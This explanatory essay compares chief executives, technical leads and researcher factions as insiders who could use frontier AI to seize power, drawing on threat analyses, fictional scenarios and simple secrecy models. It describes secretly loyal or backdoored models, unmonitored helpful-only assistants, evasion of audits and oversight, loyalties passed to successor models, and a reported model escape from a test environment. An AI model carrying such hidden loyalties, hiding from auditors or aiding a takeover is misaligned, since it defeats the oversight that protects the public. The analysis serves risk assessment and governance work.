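# Chief executives and small researcher factions: who inside an AI company could use its AI to seize power

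## The two kinds of insider and what each would need

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, help with scientific research and do office work in government. A fairly small number of employees decide how each model behaves and who may use it.

An insider threat exists when someone with legitimate access to an organisation could misuse that access. In an AI company, the familiar version is theft, above all of a model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training. A newer concern is that an insider could use the models to take power over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that once AI is capable enough, a very small group or even one person could stage a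 coup, including in an established democracy.

### Authority and secrecy

A chief executive or a researcher faction could try to use the company's AI to seize power. The chief executive has formal authority over the whole company, and "executives" also includes the few who share that authority, such as a president or chief scientist. A researcher faction is a small group of employees below executive level who act together, covertly and without authorisation.

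Both would have to hide their aim, since even a chief executive could not announce a plan to take over the state and expect the staff to carry it out. But their individual steps would look different. A chief executive's request for a special version of a model, or for access that nobody else has, looks like ordinary management. A researcher who takes the same thing has broken a rule, or at least done something a colleague might ask about. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe the two positions similarly. Senior leaders can often override security controls, can justify unusual access as a business need and may influence internal reviews. Junior researchers and engineers work directly on training data and model weights, without an executive's visibility.

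Some people fit neither description well. The hardest to place is the technical lead, a senior employee who runs part of model training. Her team will treat her instructions as routine, but she has no special authority outside her part of the work. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, groups technical leads with senior executives because both have direct access to the training infrastructure and can use models without safety restrictions. The grouping makes sense for access but fits less well for authority, since a technical lead still answers to somebody who can ask what a training run is for.

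A chief executive might also work through a few loyal lieutenants and hide the plan from everyone else. This resembles a faction that includes the chief executive, but it belongs with the chief executive's case because the executive's authority changes what the lieutenants risk. If a colleague questions them, they can say that the chief executive gave the order.

Banerjee and Aarne list foreign intelligence recruits among the likely insiders, along with people who have ideological motives or personal grievances. A recruited engineer, like any member of a faction, has to act without permission, but an intelligence service can supply money and expertise, and the beneficiary is abroad. A foreign service could in principle also recruit an executive, who could use their authority for the same task. Heads of state and generals could attempt a coup from outside the company, and Forethought counts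 them among the biggest risks. An insider might end up working for one of them.

### The training pipeline

How much any of these people could do depends on their company's training pipeline, the steps from collecting data through training and testing to choosing which model to deploy. Companies organise these steps differently and publish little about who staffs each one, so the division of labour below is a typical one.

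Work starts with engineers gathering very large quantities of text, code and images, and researchers writing filters to remove duplicates, junk and harmful material. Team leads usually decide what goes in, and an executive would rarely look at the contents. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, lists generating and filtering training data among the hands-on work that companies have almost entirely passed to agents.

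In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across all of that data, a process that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Researchers choose the model's design and settings, and infrastructure engineers keep the hardware running. Because a large run is so expensive, senior people decide whether to start one. Pistillo and colleagues class this as a consequential go/no-go decision, and they find that such decisions still rest with chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers who administer a company's safety policy.

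Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them. Researchers show the model examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards some outputs and penalises others. Safety and policy staff help to write the guidelines behind the scores, and models increasingly do the scoring. This stage largely determines whom a model will help, and with what. Team leads can approve most of the smaller experiments, but the largest decisions are made at company level. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, and a hold on the largest planned run, while the company tightened its monitoring and tested its safeguards.

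Testing comes next, although it overlaps with training. Evaluation teams measure what a model can do, and red-teamers try to provoke it into harmful behaviour. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI runs scalable evaluations on every covered model before deployment and also weighs evidence from human experts and outside testers.

To learn what a model can do without its safeguards, testers often use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. For example, it would help find a way into a bank's network, which the public version would refuse to do. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, raised the possibility that a malicious insider with privileged access could direct an unrestricted model at a massive cyberattack.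 Such an insider would only need access to the model and would not have to change anything in the pipeline. According to Forethought, ordinary employees had access to helpful-only models in 2025.

The last step is choosing which model to deploy. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can accept or reject the advice, with oversight from a board committee. That committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments. Approval for internal use also matters, because a model used inside the company may write the code and filter the data for its successor.

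People at the top of the pipeline hold most of the authority but do little of the hands-on work, so they depend on what those below send them. Pistillo and colleagues note that superiors tend to approve the options their subordinates prepare. They also describe a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had been covertly instructed to favour. An insider who could steer the agents might therefore shape decisions that formally belong to somebody else. As of November 2026, agents wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. At the companies that have released figures, dedicated human reviewers see less than 0.01% of what agents do.

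### Loyalty and access

An insider with control over the pipeline could use it for several purposes, one of which is to give a model a secret loyalty. A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately puts into a model to advance one actor's interests, and hides from the model's operators, auditors and users. The actor who benefits is the principal. Suppose a ministry buys a model to draft briefings. The briefings are good, except that whenever a decision affects a certain businessman, they leave out the facts that would hurt him. He arranged this, and nobody at the ministry knows.

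Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between crude and sophisticated versions. In a crude version, the model gives a fixed response to a particular cue, whereas in a sophisticated one it looks for ways to serve its principal across many situations without needing a cue. The crude version would be of limited use to somebody who wants to take over a state, unless he could foresee when he would need it.

An overt loyalty is a model's openly documented duty to follow a particular person or office. Forethought imagines a president who deploys AI systems throughout the executive branch and publicly demands that they put his directives first. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, whereas a secret loyalty is designed to escape all three.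 The president in Forethought's example gets his way despite press criticism and resignations, so openness only gives opponents a chance to object.

Exclusive access means that only one or a few people can use the most capable models. A company might finish a model with exceptional hacking ability, judge it too dangerous for general use and restrict it to the chief executive and two deputies. The model could be entirely honest and the arrangement would still be dangerous, because no one else would have comparable help. In 2025 Forethought described much wider access, with employees using the newest models internally and the public receiving restricted versions some months later.

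A faction could hardly write itself into an access rule or a published duty of obedience. A secret loyalty requires someone to interfere with training and hide it, which a person might do with authority, technical skill or both.

### From a company's models to a state

A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the country and employees to keep turning up for work, and all of them can refuse. Forethought's argument starts from the possibility that AI systems replace enough of these people for their refusal to stop mattering. Whoever controls the systems would then control what the army or the ministry does. Forethought estimates that if AI came to use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, a company could probably run millions or billions of copies of its AI by 2030.

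From there a company insider would have several routes, which Forethought traces to three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to institutional leaders, secret loyalties and exclusive access. Models with a secret loyalty could end up in military equipment and later act for whoever they secretly serve. That loyalty could date from years before any military purchase, because models inside the company help build later models and could pass it on. Someone with exclusive access to superior hacking ability could seize the army's existing autonomous weapons. Someone with exclusive access to weapons research, and enough robots to staff the factories, could build an armed force in secret.

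AI could also supply political strategy, propaganda and legal advice for a traditional coup or for gradually removing checks on a leader's power. These routes seem to suit a politician better than a company insider, who would probably need an ally in office.

All of this assumes AI well beyond today's, though the gap is smaller in some areas than in others. Forethought had in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. The gap in hacking has narrowed since April 2025. In July 2026, as Transformer reported, OpenAI disclosed that models running without guardrails had broken out of a test environment and into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

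The distance has also shrunk for AI research. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the model did most of a task from a general request, while people supervised the work, approved the result and still chose the overall direction.

Armies of machines that could replace soldiers remain hypothetical. It is also unclear whether current models could sustain the sophisticated kind of secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone else, but thought this might change in the near future.

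### Four questions

How the chief executive compares with the researcher faction turns on access, coordination, exposure to detection and motive.

Access depends on which stages of the pipeline a person can change, and how. A chief executive can reach every stage by giving orders, but may lack the skill to alter a training run and so need an employee or an AI agent to do it. A researcher can make a change himself at the stage where he works, but the change must then survive later training and testing, and his superiors must choose that model for deployment. Working directly on models does not always give a researcher free access to them. OpenAI, for example, lists approval by several people among its controls on the weights of unreleased models.

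Coordination here means how many people must knowingly take part, and how many must fail to notice or be out of the way. These numbers can fall over time. Each task that passes from an employee to an AI agent removes one person who might refuse or talk, unless the agent itself refuses. Forethought recommends that companies train their AI research systems to refuse when someone asks for help with a secret loyalty. As agents take over more tasks, it matters more who can give them instructions that nobody else reads.

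A log entry, a suspicious colleague or an alignment audit (an investigation of a trained model meant to find hidden goals or behaviour) could expose either insider, but a chief executive might be harder to stop once detected. A manager who catches a researcher can suspend him the same day. An employee who suspects the chief executive has to persuade the board, a regulator or the press, and the chief executive's staff may control the evidence.

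Motive is the hardest of the four to study because someone planning to seize power has good reason to hide it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that commanding a transformative system could tempt or pressure executives to seize power, but they don't estimate how many would give in. Members of a faction, unlike a chief executive acting alone, must also agree on whom the model should serve and then trust one another to build it that way.

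## Why most threat analyses rank executives first

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think that a secretly loyal model would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI company. They say it could also serve a government official, a foreign adversary or a "senior employee". On security, they think the most significant threat comes from insiders, especially senior executives who have, or could demand, permission to use unrestricted models or to tamper with new ones.

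A model may serve someone other than the person who tampered with it. An engineer could make a model loyal to his chief executive because the chief executive told him to, or to a foreign government because it paid him. A faction of researchers could also tamper with a model to make it loyal to the faction itself.

Forethought's case for ranking executives first rests on its three risk factors, which favour the chief executive to different degrees.

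### AI workforces loyal to a leader

Forethought imagines a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would harm productivity and wins. Nobody in the story is planning a coup, but the company ends up with a workforce that would carry out unethical orders as long as they were legal, which might well include an order to give the next model a secret loyalty.

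Members of a faction could try giving the agents the same order, but the chief executive, unlike them, could decide whom the agents obey. Forethought points out that executives have wide latitude in running their companies, and it sees no significant obstacle to their automating AI development. Executives also have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, so a chief executive with no thought of taking power might build a workforce that he or a successor could later misuse. Forethought acknowledges that leaders who worry about future tyranny may prefer clear rules against such loyalties. It compares them to George Washington and most of the presidents after him, who chose not to seek a third term.

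Who gains power depends a lot on how a company organises the automation. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson said the worst arrangement would be for all the AI systems to report to one person. He thought it much better to automate team by team, with people overseeing each team's work and some separation between teams, so that nobody could interfere with the whole system. This would take power away from the chief executive, but it might give some to the technical lead, who would direct a team of agents.

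### Secret loyalties

The strongest argument for ranking a faction first is its technical skill, at least for now. In 2025 Forethought judged that training a model to deceive its users took a lot of technical work, and that doing so to a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of people help to develop a model such as GPT-5, and that they might notice tampering and report it. A chief executive therefore has to ask for help from people who may refuse. A faction also has to hide the tampering from its colleagues, but its members can do the technical work themselves.

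Automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors with few or no human researchers, would reverse this advantage. A chief executive with sole use of such systems could have them do all the tampering, and there might be hardly anyone left to notice. Forethought's ranking is therefore mostly a prediction about a company that has automated its research, and it describes today's companies less well.

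Even in an automated company, a chief executive would have reasons to hesitate. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson pointed out that a company cannot foresee every test that outsiders or its own employees might run. Training records might reveal the plan, and a new testing method could expose an old model years later. A faction would face the same risks with less control over them. Forethought warns that auditors might miss a secret loyalty because they lack access to a model's internals or training data, perhaps on grounds of safety, national security or intellectual property. A chief executive can use those grounds to keep auditors out, but a researcher who tried to do so would draw attention.

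The model, or others built with its help, would also have to reach the army or the government. Davidson does not expect a general-purpose model to control every drone and robot directly. He expects hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, with military contractors checking the designs, and he thinks it might prove too hard to bring them all under one company's control. He also agreed with the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, that a plotter would probably want to spread the company's AI faster than its rivals spread theirs, because a military that relied on another company for half of its AI would be much harder to take over. A chief executive can push for military contracts and set the pace of deployment, while a faction cannot. However, Davidson expects by default that AI companies will deploy their systems everywhere anyway, in which case a faction might not need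 that influence.

### Exclusive access

Exclusive access favours the chief executive most clearly. Davidson noted on AXRP that a head of state would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get such access, while an AI company has it by default. Forethought expects that a chief executive could demand sole use of the company's newest capabilities on grounds of security or productivity. *the coup that arrived early*, a post on the online forum LessWrong summarising Forethought's report, gives the same reason for its ranking, that leaders can make this demand without causing obvious alarm.

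Members of a faction might gain access to a powerful model, but they have no authority to shut out the safety team or the board. At best, they would have a short period when only they understood what a new model could do.

A chief executive could probably also divert computing power with less scrutiny than a researcher could. Davidson estimated for 80,000 Hours that a leader who secretly diverted 1% of the computing power used to develop superhuman AI could have the equivalent of a million very capable people working on ways to seize power. A researcher who took that much would probably have to explain it to whoever manages the company's chips, while a chief executive could call it a confidential project.

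Exclusive access would also help a chief executive where he is otherwise weakest. Forethought suggests he could use the AI's superior research and hacking capabilities to create secret loyalties that nobody else can detect.

### Access, cover and staying power

Banerjee's 2026 essay on secretly loyal AIs also treats AI company leaders as a main concern, along with state actors. He groups senior executives with technical leads because both have access to training. He argues that they can also bypass security and monitoring requirements, and that they will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over.

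Staying power matters because many researchers may have lost their jobs or their access before anyone makes an attempt. Banerjee thinks creating a secret loyalty will probably be too hard for an individual researcher without a great deal of help from AI, and that an attacker would likely wait until AI systems can do AI research on their own. By then, the people with the most relevant skills today could be gone, and those who remained would need less skill to create a secret loyalty.

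This argument holds only if companies cut their research staff soon after AI can do most of the technical work. If the cuts came several years later, many researchers would have both powerful AI help and a company login in the meantime. Something like this may already be starting at Anthropic, where Claude leads a growing share of the research but people still supervise it.

Banerjee groups executives with technical leads, which makes the argument less helpful for comparing a chief executive with the staff below, because their positions protect them differently. A chief executive can pass off an odd request as a business need almost anywhere in the company, whereas a technical lead's routine duties protect her only within her own area of work. A chief executive might also be able to waive a monitoring rule, while a lead who bypassed it would be breaking it.

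The chief executive also has more staying power than the technical lead, because he helps decide whom AI replaces and she keeps her job only as long as he wants her there. If Banerjee had assessed the two separately, the lead would probably have ranked higher on direct access today and lower on cover and staying power.

### Formal and working access

These analyses tend to conflate two kinds of access. Formal access is the right to demand something, such as a copy of a model or a new training run. Working access is the skill and credentials to use it oneself. A chief executive may have the right to see every file on the company's training cluster but no account to open them with. A researcher may have an account and know how to use it, but have permission to work on only one project.

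On AXRP, Filan asked Davidson whether the head of a company's alignment team, which checks models for unintended goals, would be in a very good position to create a secret loyalty. Davidson said he had normally thought the people in post-training would be best placed, since they give a model its personality and goals. He added that the ideal coalition would also include the alignment team, so that the people responsible for finding a secret loyalty were in on the plan. Neither group needs to include an executive. Davidson was talking about working access, whereas the argument for ranking executives first relies more on formal access.

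The table compares the three positions, on the assumption that each person acts alone.

| | Formal access | Working access | What automated AI research would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can demand almost any model, record or training run, subject to the board | Often little; needs employees or AI agents to do the technical work | Agents could supply the missing skill |
| Technical lead | Can direct work in her own part of training, but answers to executives | Considerable in her own part of the pipeline, weaker elsewhere | She could do more with fewer people, if she kept her job |
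| Ordinary researcher | Covers only the work his managers assign | Often good, but narrow | Agents could widen his skills, but he might lose his access or his job |

Formal access is easier to turn into working access than the other way round. A chief executive can ask for an account or tell somebody to carry out a task, although this creates a witness. A researcher who wants formal access has to win a promotion or mislead someone who already has it.

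A technical lead can start a training run without special permission and understands what it does, so she may need fewer accomplices than a chief executive or a small faction of researchers would. Her access alone may make her better placed to seize power today than the chief executive she works for. But other teams test what her team produces, and other people decide whether to release it.

### The case for the faction

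The main argument for worrying more about researchers is that they have the technical skill. Even a chief executive who used to be a researcher would probably need help with a delicate change to a current training run, whereas post-training staff make such changes as part of their job. Forethought acknowledges that technical staff often fine-tune models (train them a little further for a particular purpose), and that any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks the company's rules for its behaviour. This routine work would therefore help researchers, too, hide a harmful change.

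A faction may not need seniority. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson warned that anyone with extensive access rights who can change a system without approval could run a secret side project. The project could influence the finished model even if other employees were overseeing parts of the process. The person running it might be a chief executive, an infrastructure engineer or a technical lead.

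Outside help could make up for a faction's small size. Forethought thinks that major foreign adversaries will probably have insiders in one another's leading AI projects, and that a few of them could accomplish a lot if their government supported them with hacking and research into secret loyalties. An executive acting only for himself would lack this backing, although he could use the company's own resources.

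Executives also attract more attention, but this scrutiny probably constrains them less than it seems to. Boards can dismiss a chief executive, and journalists follow what he says and whom he meets, while hardly anyone outside the company knows the name of an engineer who filters training data. Journalists do not normally see training records, though, and a board relies heavily on what management tells it. Davidson said on AXRP that there are in practice few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies. An ordinary researcher has a manager and colleagues who may review his code, and they are much more likely than a board member or a journalist to notice a strange change to a training run.

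These arguments make a faction more plausible than Forethought's brief mention of a senior employee suggests. But a faction would still lack the formal access needed to keep a model to itself or get it adopted by the army. It might create a model with a secret loyalty and then wait for years, hoping that the company sells that model to the right ministry.

None of the three sources (Forethought, Banerjee and the LessWrong post) ranks lower-level insiders above executives. Davidson's remark about post-training staff comes closest, but it is about who could do the work, which is a narrower question than who is most likely to attempt a takeover. Other authors may disagree. The agreement among these three is weaker evidence than it looks, because Banerjee thanks Davidson for feedback and the LessWrong post retells Forethought's argument. They are also reasoning about companies from the outside,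 and when Filan said he did not know exactly how AI companies organise their teams, Davidson said he didn't either.

### Risk per person and risk per group

An executive could be far more dangerous than any one researcher even if researchers as a group were more likely to try to seize power. There are only a few executives, while hundreds of employees work on some part of the training pipeline. Banerjee's possible principals likewise include a few leaders and officials, whom he would check first, and many more technical insiders, to whom he gives lower priority.

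If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of trying, the chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has four executives, each with a 1% chance of attempting a takeover at some point, and 500 researchers with access to the pipeline, each with a 0.01% chance. Each executive is a hundred times as likely to try as each researcher, but the chance that at least one person tries is about 3.9% for the executives and 4.9% for the researchers. Because there are 125 researchers for every executive, the two groups' chances would be about equal if each executive were 125 times as likely to try as each researcher.

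The risk of a takeover also depends on how often attempts succeed. If one executive attempt in ten would work and only one researcher attempt in a hundred, the chance of a successful takeover is about 0.4% from the executives and 0.05% from the researchers. That again makes the executives the larger risk, by a factor of eight. The calculation also overstates the risk from researchers, because it treats each of them as able to act alone. A faction has to form first, and someone who would like to join one may never find a like-minded colleague.

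Nobody has good estimates for these probabilities. Davidson told AXRP that he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and called the number "very made up". That figure includes coups by heads of state as well as by people in AI companies, and he did not split the AI company share between executives and staff.

An executive may still be more likely than a researcher to try to seize power. Forethought suggests that many people might do so only if they happened to be in a position to. An executive could reach that position just by running a successful company. A researcher would usually have to break a rule before knowing whether a takeover was possible, which probably deters most people who are only tempted.

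Filan countered that the heads of AI companies seem to have comfortable lives and therefore a lot to lose, and that they would have to worry that a model trained to scheme for them was scheming for itself. Davidson was not convinced that this worry would stop them, since a company that releases a powerful model has already accepted some risk of that kind. He agreed that companies that took the danger seriously would have reason to pause, and he thought some executives might be unwilling to go as far as creating a secret loyalty.

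The size of the groups and their chances of success will change as AI takes over more of the research. If the company in the example replaced 480 of its 500 researchers, the chance that one of the remaining 20 would try to seize power would fall to about 0.2%, assuming each is no more likely to try than before. The company would still have four executives, who would no longer need the researchers' help.

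## How many people must be in on it: scenarios and a simple model

A chief executive who no longer needed researchers might still need someone to give him access. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, published Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. It describes whom the chief executive would have to ask, and for what. Although it is fiction, it is more specific about people and permissions than the threat analyses are.

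### One man, an assistant and a few employees

The story takes place at OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the world in AI. By July 2027 it has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers, and a model called Agent-3 does most of its software research. The chief executive expects the government to push him aside once it understands what is coming. He wonders whether he could make the company's models secretly loyal to him, but he lacks the technical skill to do it himself, and he doesn't dare ask his engineers for something that might count as treason.

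He asks his AI assistant instead, a helpful-only copy of Agent-3 that he already uses to think through company policy. Nobody monitors it, and it keeps no record of their conversations. The assistant works out what access it would need. He already has many administrative permissions, and over the next month he quietly collects more in case he decides to go ahead.

In August he decides to go ahead. He still lacks some permissions, so he asks a few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams to grant them discreetly. He tells them he is investigating insider threats, which is easy to believe because the company has just discovered Chinese spies. Copies of the assistant do the technical work, and the next model, Agent-4, is loyal to him.

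Only one person knows the purpose. A few others know that they have given the chief executive unusual access, and they have a plausible reason for it. Everyone else must fail to notice, which happens in the story because few people still look at the research, the spy scare has stopped teams from talking to one another, and the company never made security a priority for fear of slowing down.

The government then puts OpenBrain under a committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but by then he no longer needs it. Agent-4 passes the loyalty on to its successor, Agent-5. Rival chief executives are suspicious and get permission to examine Agent-5 with their own AIs, which are too weak to find anything. Agent-5 spreads through the economy and the armed forces. A politician with close ties to the chief executive wins the 2028 presidential election, and the chief executive rules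 from behind the president without ever having confided in another person.

A group of researchers could hardly have used the same cover story, since nobody would expect them to run a confidential investigation. A faction with a member on the security team might have used it, but the employees who granted the access could have checked with a manager. A chief executive who asks for access is also the person those employees would normally check with.

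### Assumptions and odds

The AI Futures Project states four assumptions behind the plot: developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend; detecting a system's goals is harder, so nobody catches the plot in time; one company in one country has a commanding lead; and that company's chief executive is hungry for power and takes it when he gets the chance.

The first two assumptions are in tension, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. A company that cannot tell what goals its AI has will struggle to know whether it instilled the right ones. The chief executive has the same problem, and doubts about the AI's loyalty might deter him. The AI Futures Project thinks a takeover by a chief executive would be less likely if giving AI the right goals took a government-led slowdown, because officials would be watching the company from the inside.

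The assumption of a commanding lead already looked doubtful a few months later. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a scenario set in the same fictional world, notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. Close competition makes it harder for any one group to act against the government and civil society. It would probably hinder a faction even more than an executive. In the scenario, OpenBrain's chief executive gets rid of his American rivals by having the company lobby the government to merge their computing power into a single project, which researchers acting in secret could not do.

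Individual members of the AI Futures team give estimates ranging from 2% to 20% for the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that AI systems do not take over themselves. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely would halve those figures, to between 1% and 10%. The team adds that the probability is higher if it includes a cabal of several people, but it gives no number, and such a cabal might consist entirely of executives. There is therefore no estimate for a researcher faction to compare with the 2% to 20%.

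A scenario can show that a sequence of events is consistent, or draw attention to a step that nobody had considered, such as an assistant that keeps no logs, but it can't show how often such a sequence would occur. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* offers its five scenarios as starting points for planning, so that policymakers can test a policy against several futures. The AI Futures scenario also suits this use, which is more modest than prediction.

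A scenario also can't show that executives are more dangerous than researchers, because its author chooses who seizes power. The AI Futures Project warns readers not to anchor too heavily on this one and mentions a head of state or a small group as alternatives. One reader replied with a list of other scenarios worth writing, which included a president, a power struggle inside a committee, and rival companies with power-hungry leaders, but no group of researchers. Forecasters may have good reasons for neglecting such a group, but that isn't evidence that it would fail.

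### Whether quiet influence would be enough

One reader who discussed the scenario online found its ending harder to believe than its beginning. In the ending, Agent-5 wins the country over by slightly favouring the chief executive in the media and slightly hindering his rivals. The reader guessed, with low confidence, that such nudges would increase the chief executive's odds of becoming de facto dictator at most tenfold. A tenfold increase would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 1%.

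Kastner answered that Agent-5 would be active all over the internet and could tailor its nudges to particular groups and individuals. He argued that social media and disinformation already shape many people's opinions, and that a superintelligent AI could make this influence much more powerful. The reader accepted that the plan would probably work if the AI were wildly superhuman at politics, which Agent-5 is meant to be. But he still doubted that a weaker AI could shift the balance of power that far without the losers noticing.

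Kastner also stressed that the chief executive in his scenario starts out with power and prestige, which matters a good deal when comparing him with researchers. An unknown engineer might start with a one-in-a-million chance, and a tenfold improvement would leave him at about one in 100,000. A faction with a secretly loyal model would probably have to do something much more forceful, or find a famous ally for the model to promote.

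### The committee in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain comes from an earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which has two endings. In one of them, a group of people has the opportunity that Kastner gives to one man.

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The government then merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain, and the committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

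Some of these people fantasise about taking over the world. A few executives and members of the security team could give the models a secret loyalty, but nobody tries. Some of those who could do it aren't ruthless enough. Others fear that their allies or the AIs would back out and betray them. The models' reasoning has also become easier to read, so a secret loyalty would be harder to hide.

The committee then adopts two rules that make plotting harder. All its members must approve any change to the document that sets out how the models should behave. Each member, with the help of staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models. As the 2028 election approaches, the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI, partly on principle and partly because any member could go to the press.

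The chief executive in Kastner's scenario avoids all this by acting before the committee exists. Shared logs are of little use once the model everyone consults works for one of them. A committee might also decide to keep power itself. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the members hand control to Congress or purge the dissenters and rule indefinitely, and treats both outcomes as plausible.

The scenario has the same limits as Kastner's. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but it still calls its own task impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war. The members' fear of betrayal is a guess about human nature, though a reasonable one.

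### A simple model of secrecy

A simple model shows how quickly that fear should grow with the number of people involved. Suppose *k* people know about a plan, and each independently has a probability *q* of reporting it before it succeeds. The chance that nobody reports it is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. If *q* is 10%, two people have an 81% chance of keeping the secret (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

| Who has been told | Chance that each reports | Chance that the plan stays secret |
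|---|---|---|
| Two people who know the purpose | 10% | 81% |
| Eight people who know the purpose | 10% | 43% |
| Twenty people who know the purpose | 10% | 12% |
| Three helpers who do not know the purpose | 3% | 91% |

The last row resembles Kastner's scenario. The three helpers don't know the plan's purpose, so they have less to report, and the example gives each a 3% chance of reporting the odd request. If they knew the purpose and each had a 10% chance of reporting it, the plan would have only a 73% chance of staying secret. With these numbers, an executive would run about the same risk of exposure with seven helpers who don't know the purpose as with two confederates who do.

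All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often people report a plot to seize power with AI, and reporting rates in workplace fraud are only a rough guide. The results also depend heavily on *q*. Eight people would keep the secret 85% of the time if each had a 2% chance of reporting it, but only 17% of the time if each had a 20% chance. A faction of close friends could therefore be less likely to be exposed than an executive who misjudges one assistant.

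The risk of exposure also grows with time. If *q* were 3% per year, eight people would have only about a 30% chance of keeping their secret for five years. This would hurt a faction that planted a loyalty in a model early and then waited for the army to use that model's successors. An executive who could wait until AI was nearly powerful enough, and then act within weeks, would have to keep the secret for less time.

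The formula covers only people who know something about the plot. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project considers whether a small group is more likely to succeed than a lone leader, and notes that a larger group leaves fewer potential whistleblowers outside it. A chief executive might recruit the people who run security and alignment, or rely on junior employees who are devoted to him. If enough of the staff worshipped him and the likely whistleblowers were out of the way, the group could do much of the work almost openly.

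Recruiting someone makes a plot less likely to be exposed whenever she is less likely to report it from the inside than to discover and report it from the outside. Suppose the head of alignment has a 40% chance of discovering and reporting the plot if she is left out, but only a 10% chance of reporting it if she is invited to join. Inviting her then raises the chance that she doesn't expose it from 60% to 90%. The 10% has to include the chance that she refuses and goes straight to the board.

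On the other side, according to the footnote, powerful AI may remove most of the need for human allies. The footnote also describes many of today's prominent authoritarian regimes as looking more like one-person takeovers than small conspiracies, even where the dictator used people who knew little of the plan. It draws no firm conclusion, and the groups it describes all form around a chief executive. Researchers plotting on their own would have fewer outsiders to deal with but would lack a chief executive's authority over them.

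### Where independence fails

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each person decides independently. People in a conspiracy influence one another, and they choose whom to trust.

A carefully selected group tends to be less likely to leak than the formula suggests. Suppose half of all factions are so close-knit that nobody would ever report, while in the other half each member has a 20% chance of reporting. The average chance per member is still 10%, but a faction of eight would keep its secret about 58% of the time, compared with 43% if every member had the same chance, because the close-knit half never leaks. Researchers who have worked together for years might form such a group, though they might also overestimate how close they are.

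Fear has the opposite effect, because someone who expects another member to talk has a reason to talk first, especially if the first to confess can hope for leniency. This reason grows stronger as more people know, so *q* itself may rise with *k*. In that case, a group of twenty would have less than a 12% chance of keeping the secret.

The executive's three helpers are not independent either. They have all heard the same cover story, and if they compare notes, they may realise that together they have handed over far more than any investigation would need. One conversation could raise each helper's chance of reporting well above 3%. In Kastner's story, the spy scare prevents that conversation.

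The formula doesn't suit AI agents well, because copies of one model have had the same training and would probably all help or all refuse. It makes more sense to count a thousand copies as one member of the group, with its own chance of reporting the plot, than as a thousand accomplices. Kastner's chief executive has a model that never refuses, so this chance is close to zero. For a faction of two using a model with a 30% chance of reporting them, the chance of keeping the secret would fall from 81% to 57%.

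### How far AI research is automated

How many people a plotter must tell depends on how much of the work AI can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, traces the company's progress from people writing code on laptops, to chatbots that produced short snippets, to agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which the company said it had not yet reached, agents would build and train their successors.

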